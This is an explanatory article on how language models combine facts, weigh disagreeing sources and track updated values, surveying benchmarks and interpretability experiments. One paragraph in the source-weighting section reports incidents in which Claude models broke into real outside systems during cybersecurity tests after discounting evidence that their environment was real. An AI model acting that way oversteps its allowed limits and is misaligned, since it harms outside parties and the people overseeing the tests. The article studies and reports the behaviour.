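No model did much better than chance with four facts. For Opus and Gemini, Greenblatt wrote the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These contain no useful information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that undetected reasoning inflated the scores.

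In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such questions. One of his test cases asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

An assistant has an easier task when the facts are in documents it is reading than when it must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using chains of one to six Wikidata facts, with reasoning switched off. In one version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, along with 16 similar chains as distractors. In the other, the model had to rely on memory, and the researchers kept only chains in which it knew every fact. They focused on large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. All of these joined two facts from the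 prompt perfectly, but succeeded only 37% to 64% of the time from memory. With four or more facts from memory, none exceeded 12%.

Longer chains were difficult even when the prompt supplied the facts. Kimi correctly answered 99% of questions with three facts, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. When the facts used real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and memory, accuracy with six facts was between 36% and 71%.

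The same models did much worse on random networks, which the prompt described as a list of connected pairs. They nearly always named a direct neighbour of a given point correctly, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. These questions have no words like "director" to show which connection to follow, and the answer must not also be a direct neighbour, so this test requires more than joining two facts.

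Smaller models may not learn to combine facts given in the prompt at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models had to give a birth year after reading three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. This result and those of Detkov and colleagues suggest that the ability appears only with much more training or in larger models.

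Written steps turn the second half of the problem into an ordinary lookup, since a model that has written "grade three" can then search the policy for that grade. But even with no limit on its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered only about 49% of the four-fact questions in Musique in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). Joren and colleagues found that many of Musique's contexts seem to contain too little information to answer the question, which may explain some of those failures.

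### Piecing together a medical record

A claims professional may have to reconstruct an injured worker's treatment from 150 visits to different doctors. Wisedocs, a company that works with medical claims documents, created the Medical Long Context Reasoning benchmark (MLCR) to test whether models can do this. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten invented cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. The easiest questions ask for single facts, such as the date of the injury. Harder ones ask why the claimant has not returned to work, which can't be determined from any single visit. Others combine a question that can be answered from the record with one that can't, so the model has to answer the first and abstain on the second.

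Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a version called MLCR-AA with 60 of the hardest questions. It asks each question three times, and three language models judge the answers by majority vote. An answer is accurate if nothing in it contradicts the record, and complete if it includes the reasoning and evidence that the question requires. It must be both to pass. These were the leading scores on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* page in late November 2026:

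| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% |

The most accurate models almost never contradicted the record, but even the most complete one left out something important in over a third of its answers. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Sol, which was not among the top three overall and so passed at most 41.7% of the time. Contradictions can explain only about one in a hundred of its answers, so more than half must have failed for another reason, mainly omissions. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is much less meaningful, at about four answers out of 180.

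The omissions can matter. One question asks whether anyone formally documented that the patient refused surgery. A model could describe every consultation correctly and never mention that the record contains no such refusal. Under Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1*, leaving out a negative finding like this makes an answer incomplete. If the human reference answer reasons from A to B to C to D, the model's answer must also include every step. This standard may be stricter than a reader needs, and it is hard for the judges to apply. A Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on accuracy in only 12.9% of a calibration sample before Wisedocs revised the instructions, and in 62.3% afterwards.

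A model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong, which may partly explain why one model leads on accuracy and another on completeness. Long answers can also fail because the test rejects any that are more than five times as long as the reference. In August, the version of Claude Opus 5 with the highest completeness score got 86.1% for completeness and 88.6% for accuracy. Even if no answer failed both tests, 74.7% should have passed both, yet no version of Opus 5 scored above 59.4% overall. Wisedocs presents this gap as evidence that models struggle to be complete and accurate at once, but failures of completeness and accuracy can't account for at least 15 points of it. The length limit is the most likely cause, though the way the judges' votes are combined could also contribute.

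The August scores are also hard to compare with November's. Claude Fable 5 led in August with 64.4%, about 20 points above November's leader. Newer models are unlikely to have become that much worse at reading medical records, so a change in the marking or the test is a more plausible explanation.

Results are much higher on AA-LCR, another Artificial Analysis test, which requires models to combine information from documents totalling 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in August 2025 with 100 questions, OpenAI's o3 led with 69%. By mid-November 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* were Kimi K3 with 88.7%, Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The test had changed slightly since then, so some of the rise may not be progress, and the differences among the three leaders are too small to mean much.

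Kimi K3 did much worse on CL-bench, where an answer has to meet every criterion on a long list. Current models can evidently combine information from several long documents, but they have more trouble when the answer must also include everything that matters. Irrelevant text doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since Wisedocs found that adding unrelated medical and insurance forms to the records lowered scores only slightly.

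### When sources disagree

Combining facts assumes that they are compatible. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collects 253 cases in which Wikipedia passages support contradictory answers to the same question. A good answer reports the disagreement, but models at the time often failed to do so, especially when they needed some reasoning to notice the contradiction.

An assistant that processes an expense claim can't always report both sides, because the employee needs one figure. Ideally, it would weight each source by how often that source is right about the matter in question. Suppose that there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that the sources make mistakes independently. A source that is right with probability $r$ should then have the weight

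$$w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

and the answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. If a model's memory is right 80% of the time, a document 90% and a user 60%, their weights are about 1.4, 2.2 and 0.4. If the document contradicts the other two, it narrowly outweighs them, and its answer has a 60% chance of being right. A source that is right only half the time has a weight of zero.

A source can deserve more weight on one question than on another. The employee is probably a better source than the policy for the date of her trip, but not for the dinner limit.

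Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured the weights that 27 models actually used. They took multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics and added short claims from a user, from documents or from both. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The right answer is a bank, but a misleading prompt says: "The answer is department store, documents say." They then fitted the formula

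$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_P P+\sum_{s\in\{U,D\}}X_s\left(\delta_s+\beta_s C_s\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. $P$ is 1 if the model was right without any claims. For the user ($U$) and the documents ($D$), $X_s$ is 1 if that source makes a claim, and $C_s$ is 1 if the claim is correct. The fitted numbers show how much each source multiplies the odds of a right answer when it is correct.

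On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o's own knowledge multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by 11 and a correct user by 8. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the figures were 15, 17 and 16, so the model weighted its own knowledge, a document and a user who says "I assume" almost equally. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, but this preference nearly vanished when the claims repeated details from the question.

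Li and colleagues describe a model as "selective" if it keeps a right answer at least half the time when a claim is wrong, and accepts a correction at least half the time when its own answer is wrong. Most of the models accepted corrections but gave way to wrong claims too. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims:

| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Before | After |
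|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no claims | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy with correct claims | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy with wrong claims | 10.7% | 51.7% |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | 18% | 67% |
| Accepted a correction | 92% | 65% |

If claims are right half the time, the original model's average accuracy is 53.7%, below the 66.1% it reached without claims. Training raised the average to 70.6%, still about four points below the trained model's accuracy without claims.

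The original model's behaviour is more reasonable than it looks from these figures, because it saw one prompt at a time and could not learn that the claims were so unreliable, and in ordinary use most documents are right. The trained model rejects about a third of correct claims when its own answer is wrong, which would be a serious fault in an assistant that reads a company's policies. Training clearly affects how much a model relies on its sources, as the third view predicts, but becoming more sceptical in general is not the same as learning to judge which source to trust. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the measured weights may not apply to current ones.

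Misjudging a source can have consequences outside a conversation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. They seem to have given their instructions too much weight relative to what they observed. However, Anthropic also blames the models' reckless pursuit of the task and describes the behaviour as misaligned, so weighing the evidence better might not have been enough to prevent it.

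### Text and images together

Some of the evidence that an assistant needs may be in a map, a chart or a scanned receipt. *CLBench-V* tests this with 3,443 tasks at three levels, which are meant to show whether a model fails to find the evidence, to apply it or to learn from it. These are the scores of three of the six models tested:

| Level | Example | InternVL3.5-30B | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.4 |
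|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context grounding: find and combine evidence | Plan a subway route from a map | 30.8% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| New information: apply supplied facts using familiar skills | Calculate a company's return on equity from its report | 13.1% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| New knowledge: learn a rule or conclusion from the context | Infer a medical paper's findings | 35.4% | 19.6% | 6.9% |

Return on equity shows what the middle level involves. The benchmark calculates it as

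$$\frac{\text{profit}}{\text{revenue}}\times\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{assets}}\times\frac{\text{assets}}{\text{equity}}$$

Revenue and assets cancel out of the formula, so a company with a profit of €12 million and equity of €80 million has a return on equity of 15%. The model needs only two figures, but they may be many pages apart in a report full of similar ones. GPT-5.4 had the best score on this task, but got only 12.6% of the answers exactly right. Since the formula is standard, the difficulty is more likely to be finding the right figures and keeping them apart from those for other years or parts of the business.

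The other two levels are harder to interpret. InternVL has the highest overall score, 28.5%, but it leads on only two of the 14 sets of tasks. Those two sets happen to contain nearly half of all the questions. One of them supplies most of the new-knowledge level. It gives the model a medical paper with the results removed and asks what the researchers found, which is closer to making a prediction than to learning from the context. The score for a paper is

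$$\max\left(0,\frac{\text{correct findings}-\text{unsupported findings}}{\text{findings in the paper}}\right)$$

If a paper has five findings and a model lists four of them along with three unsupported ones, it scores 20%. One more unsupported finding reduces the score to zero. GPT-5.4's 6.9% at this level could therefore reflect a habit of listing too many possibilities as well as an inability to draw conclusions. CLBench-V shows that these models, none of them from the newest generation, often fail when the evidence includes images, but it shows less clearly where they go wrong.

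### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for assistants, counts a wrong answer as a reasoning error only if the model received every fact in the chain. Researchers could apply the same check to the case of the employee who should receive €30 but is told €50.

They would first ask the assistant separately for her grade and for the limit that applies to grade three. If it couldn't answer one of these questions, either the search never supplied the right document or the model overlooked the passage. If it answered both, they would delete the colleague's message and repeat the original question. If the answer changed to €30, that would suggest the assistant had trusted the colleague too much. If it stayed at €50, they would put the two facts next to each other in a short prompt and ask again. Another wrong answer would suggest that the model couldn't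 combine the facts. A correct one would mean that it could, but had trouble when they were scattered through longer documents.

Researchers could use a slightly different test when a model's answer fails to mention relevant gaps in a medical record. They could first ask the model directly about each gap. If it correctly answered that no doctor had documented a refusal of surgery, for example, they could repeat the original question with an instruction to include relevant gaps. A better answer would suggest that the model could identify the gaps but had not treated them as part of the original answer.

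Because a model may follow a source for good reasons, researchers need a separate test of trust. They could show the model a source's record on ten earlier questions, then have the source contradict what the model remembers. A source that got nine right should have considerable influence, and one that got five right should have almost none. A model that followed both equally often would be ignoring reliability, even if it could correctly report each source's record.

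## When facts or wishes change along the way

When a later message lowers the travel policy's dinner limit, the conversation still contains both limits, and an assistant that wrongly applies the old one makes a stale-binding error. People also change their minds, add details they left out and drop a subject halfway, usually without marking any of this as an update.

### Overwriting a value

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) introduces CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory), a set of tests of when and why models return old values. The simplest test assigns several values in turn to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model must give the latest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, made 333 errors, 331 of which were earlier values of the right variable. It never invented a value, and it made almost no errors on prompts of the same length that contained no earlier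 values.

With two old values, Qwen answered 91% of the 20-line prompts and 70% of the 80-line prompts correctly. With eight, those figures fell to 51% and 38%. The most recent of the eight old values accounted for 44% of the old-value errors, compared with 12.5% if Qwen had picked among them at random. The model seems to have tracked the order only roughly, not precisely enough to find the last entry reliably.

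Stronger models need many more updates before they fail. In a version with 256 old values, GPT-4o answered four of 36 questions correctly, even with brief written reasoning, and gave an old value for the other 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues also wrote 24 procurement and scheduling problems in which requirements changed, lapsed or overrode one another. Four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts, and the rest were unusable or incomplete answers rather than bad decisions. A single change to a dinner limit should therefore be easy for a recent reasoning model.

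### How old values can outweigh the current one

Attention offers a simple account of the smaller models' errors. Suppose the current value has score $s_c$ and each of $k$ old values has score $s_o$. If attention chooses only among these values, the current one gets the share

$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+k\,e^{s_o}}=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-(s_c-s_o)}}$$

If the current value has a score of 2 and each old value has a score of 1, the current value's softmax share is 73% against one old value, 48% against three and 25% against eight. Its score stays at 2, so the drop comes from the added old values rather than from forgetting. To keep the share at 73% against $k$ old values, the gap between the scores would have to grow by $\ln k$, from 1 to about 3.1 for eight old values and to about 6.5 for 256.

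This dilution can't be the whole explanation. Even with eight old values, the current one has 25% of the weight and each old one only 9%. Guo and colleagues mostly had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so a model that copied the most heavily weighted value would still have been right. For a model to output an old value, that value's score must sometimes exceed the current one's, or later layers must somehow combine the old values' influence. If scores vary from prompt to prompt, more old values also make it more likely that one of them will score highest.

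The newest value does not automatically get the highest score either. Many models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes scores rise and fall with distance. Guo and colleagues give a toy example in which a single rotation repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the odds favour the current value by about six to one. Adding five positions of text after both values reverses those odds, although the order of the values is the same. Real models combine many rotations and can learn other ways to track order, so the example shows only that a preference for the latest value has to be learned.

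### Looking inside the models

The internal measurements used the overwrite prompts and 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning styles. Guo and colleagues trained probes on the dialogues. When Qwen2.5-7B had answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% when the labels were shuffled. The current value was therefore present inside the model, though this doesn't show whether the model used it.

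To test causes, the researchers paired 120 failed overwrite prompts with versions that Qwen answered correctly. The paired versions had the same values in the same places, but the earlier lines named other variables, so the old values no longer competed. The researchers then copied activity from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two runs, in the scores of the current and old answers, this closed. Different findings rest on different models:

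| Finding | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The current value is readable when the answer is old | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-160M | Probes beat shuffled labels in all three |
| Old values get more attention in failures than in correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Their share was 19.4 points higher; in Llama the difference was 1.2 points and could be zero |
| Copying late-layer activity repairs the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Closed 78.1% of the gap; earlier layers closed none |
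| Copying the old values' keys helps | Qwen2.5-7B | Closed 49.2% of the gap |
| Removing selected attention heads corrects errors | Pythia-160M | Corrected 38.4%, against 8.7% for random heads |

Copying the current value's key instead made Qwen's answers worse, which suggests that the problem was the competing values rather than a weak record of the current one. In Pythia-160M, a very small research model, replacing the key at the update corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

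Finally, the researchers raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, without retraining. Accuracy on held-out dialogues rose from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 47.1% to 91.9% in Gemma-2-9B and from 5.4% to 81.4% in Mistral-7B. It hardly changed in Qwen2.5-14B, where they used a cruder version of the method. Inserting a sentence that stated the current value worked better in Mistral (98.4%) and worse in Llama (65.4%). Both methods need a program that has already identified the right value, so they are more useful for testing the explanation than as practical fixes.

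One weakness of the dialogues is that in half of them, the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old choice when they compare options. Qwen gave 507 of its 589 old-value answers in that half, and a human listener might also have thought that the user had changed their mind again. When the researchers reworded the remark to say that the choice was no longer current, the share of old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. Some of the apparent selection failures may therefore have been different interpretations of what the user meant.

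Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since the plain overwrite prompts contain no such remarks. In a further test, every dialogue labelled the old choice as outdated, yet moving that statement closer to the question raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

### Two thousand moves

The strongest models that failed in tests by Guo and colleagues did so on a much harder task. A log describes 16 slots, each holding a parcel or a software file. Each of its 2,048 lines describes a move that cycles the contents of two to four slots, but only moves committed in production count. The model must name the item that ends up in one slot, without using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol answered nine of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other responses hit the output limit of 128,000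 tokens. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final contents of the slots.

That control shows that the models could read off a current state and that the hard part was reconstructing it from the log. It doesn't show that they were biased toward old values. Thirteen of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence of stale binding, because practically any wrong answer would name such an item if items moved as often as in one published example. The item that Opus was tracing there moved about once every seven lines. At that rate, a slot changes contents nearly 300 times over the log, and almost all of the 16 items pass through it.

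The same example suggests a more ordinary mistake. Opus worked backwards from the end of the log, got 210 moves right and then followed the wrong slot at line 514. If a full trace takes about 280 moves, a model that gets each one right 99.5% of the time will finish without a mistake in about 25% of cases, close to Sol's 22.5%. Small errors per step compounded in the same way in the running-total test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ruining long tasks.

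Some small follow-up tests complicate this account. Sol made no mistakes on four logs after the researchers removed the irrelevant moves, or on versions where they cancelled those moves and kept the relevant chain. In an unfinished larger run, all 18 answers returned were also correct. Sol may therefore have had more trouble finding the next relevant line among the others than following the moves.

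### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often reveal what they want over several messages. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. Nothing the user says becomes false, but if a model answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting, that answer becomes outdated, because the correct one is then five hours.

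Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was spread over several messages. Listing all the pieces in one message brought performance back to 95.1% of its original level, so the rewording did not explain the drop. Repeating all the pieces at the end recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the complete instruction, 59.1% with the pieces spread out and 76.6% when they were repeated at the end. The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

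Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. With $S$ as the set of scores for one instruction, they define

$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the distance between its good runs and its bad ones. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly still had the ability but used it erratically.

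The conclusion is plausible, but the measure is biased towards it. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 0 or 100. On these tasks, with the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A steep fall in the chance of success can therefore count entirely as lost reliability. A model that succeeds in only two runs still has some ability to solve the problem, but it would be odd to say that it has lost no ability.

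Randomness in choosing tokens explains only a little of the variation. Setting it to the lowest level reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the complete instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it received the instruction in pieces. The researchers found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers.

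Newer models still show the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o lost about 28 points across the same six kinds of task in the 2025 experiment, so Luna's loss was about half as large, though the settings differed. The rerun limited answers to 1,000 tokens. It also ran each conversation only once, so its results can't separate ability from reliability.

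Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models answer the last message again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance on the mathematics problems partly recovered when models no longer saw their past replies. Early wrong answers therefore cause some of the damage, but most of the loss in the rerun must have other causes.

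*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models in conversations where users revise their requests as well as complete them. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than with a single complete request, and GPT-5.1 often used up its allowed tool calls on programming tasks. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 by the third question, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation because later questions may be harder.

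Starting over would remove an early misunderstanding, but also everything the assistant got right. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a way to find the faulty step. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", and the traveller rejects its suggestion. The program estimates the probability $b(x)$ that the traveller wants each remaining flight $x$. For each recorded requirement $i$, it adds up the probabilities of the flights that the requirement rules out:

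$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if flight $x$ meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If three flights have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the recorded departure time excludes the first two, that requirement's score is 0.8. The program deletes requirements with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores and keeps the rest. The program needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative tested. But it requires a list of everything the user might want, which is easier to supply for flights than for most conversations.

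### A change of subject

When the user moves to a new topic, the assistant should usually stop using details from the old one. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations together and asked models, at each turn, whether the subject had changed and which earlier turns were relevant. At a change of subject, the right answer to the second question was none. The table shows how often models listed at least one earlier turn anyway:

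| Model | Factual questions | Personal chats | Personal chats with a phrase marking the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 30.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The small models often marked the subject as changed and still listed earlier turns as relevant. This can be reasonable in the personal chats, because something a person said about themselves may matter to the next topic. A low rate of such listings can also mislead, since a model that never lists earlier turns gets a perfect score. Phi-4 listed almost none after a change of subject in the factual conversations, but it was poor at detecting when the subject had changed.

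Most models were worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation, though the reasoning models declined more slowly. All ten models were old by late 2026. The models also had to produce labels rather than useful answers, so the test doesn't show how often outdated details spoil a reply.

### Changes that nobody states

The message that lowers the dinner limit states the change explicitly. An employee might instead mention that she has just moved to the German subsidiary, which has its own policy. She hasn't mentioned dinners, but the French limit no longer applies to her. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a later remark undermines an earlier memory without mentioning it. According to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), models often fail to adjust what they do next in such cases.

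A change can also happen outside the conversation. If the finance department edits the policy file after the assistant has saved a note about it, no message arrives to correct the note. *When Nothing Announces the Change* points out that many memory systems update only when they receive a new message, so a search will keep finding the outdated note. The assistant would have to check the file again, since better reasoning about the conversation wouldn't reveal the change.

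### A preference that doesn't apply now

Some remembered facts are still true but irrelevant to the present request. *HabitusMem* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If a user has moved, the new address replaces the old one. If a user has lost interest in a topic, the assistant should stop raising it. If a user buys a gift for a friend, the stored preferences shouldn't change, because the gift reveals little about the user's own taste.

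*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a valid preference should guide an answer. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations with the same preference and the same request, but the assistant should follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when choosing from four prepared replies, but in only 3.6% to 18.3% when writing their own. The usual failure was to follow the preference in both situations.

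One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the house coffee when given prepared replies, but when writing its own reply, it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this advice as a failure, but it is sensible for someone who drinks only one kind of coffee. The low scores may partly reflect debatable cases like this, and a single small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the written replies.

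Even on pairs where a model had chosen the correct prepared reply both times, it followed the preference in both of its own written replies 71.8% to 92.2% of the time. In those cases, it could recognise a suitable answer but didn't write one. The prepared replies may have helped by showing that setting the preference aside was an option.

Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, asked for advice that depends on how a user has changed over about 160,000 tokens of conversation. In some questions the user has also misremembered an event, or proposes a plan that conflicts with the direction of those changes. These are the shares of GPT-5-mini's answers that fitted the user's history:

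| Question | Full history | Only the relevant conversations | A summary of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice based on how the user has changed | 70% | 78% | 99% |
| The user's plan conflicts with those changes | 19% | 40% | 67% |
| The user misremembers an event | 1% | 4% | 12% |

Irrelevant conversations and scattered evidence explain much of the trouble in the first two rows but little in the third, where GPT-5-mini rarely corrected the user even when given a summary of the facts. It seems to have accepted the question's premise and reasoned from there. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

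### Suggestions mistaken for agreements

An assistant may also treat its own suggestion as the user's decision. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and ignores the offer in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed and ask if the user ignored the offer. With the full conversation available, Qwen3.8-Flash got both cases right in 14% of pairs and DeepSeek-Flash in 7%.

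Adding only a record of what the assistant had proposed often made the models perform worse. With one memory system, it raised the rate at which Qwen acted on an ignored proposal from 26% to 53%. Stating whether the user had accepted raised the share of pairs Qwen got right to 34%, from 9% with a record of the proposals alone. The models still failed most pairs even when the prompt stated what the user had agreed to. The test used small, inexpensive models, so it doesn't show whether leading models make the same mistake.

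### Would newer models on the same logs settle the matter?

In the overwrite test, Qwen returned old values from the prompt rather than the most typical value, which counts against the shallow-pattern view. The preference tests fit that view better, because a model could learn to mention any preference it receives, whether or not it is relevant. Models seem to answer before they have all the facts because they were trained on complete requests, and Li and colleagues cite later studies that reduced performance losses in multi-turn conversations by changing the training or how software handles the context. Based on the replacement experiments, unreliable use of context best explains small models' errors on direct updates.

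Nobody has examined the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8 in this way, and running GPT-6 Astra on the same logs wouldn't explain why those earlier models failed. A perfect score would show only that such logs are no longer too hard. A poor score would be just as hard to interpret, because almost every wrong item is one that the slot held earlier.

A better log would have 500 parcels, only 20 of which had ever been in the slot being asked about. About 4% of random wrong answers would then be old occupants, so a much higher rate would be evidence of stale binding. Researchers could also ask for the slot's contents at several points in the log to find the first mistake. If an open-weight model failed on such logs by naming old occupants, they could copy activity from successful runs into it, as they did with Qwen, and see whether it then named the current parcel.
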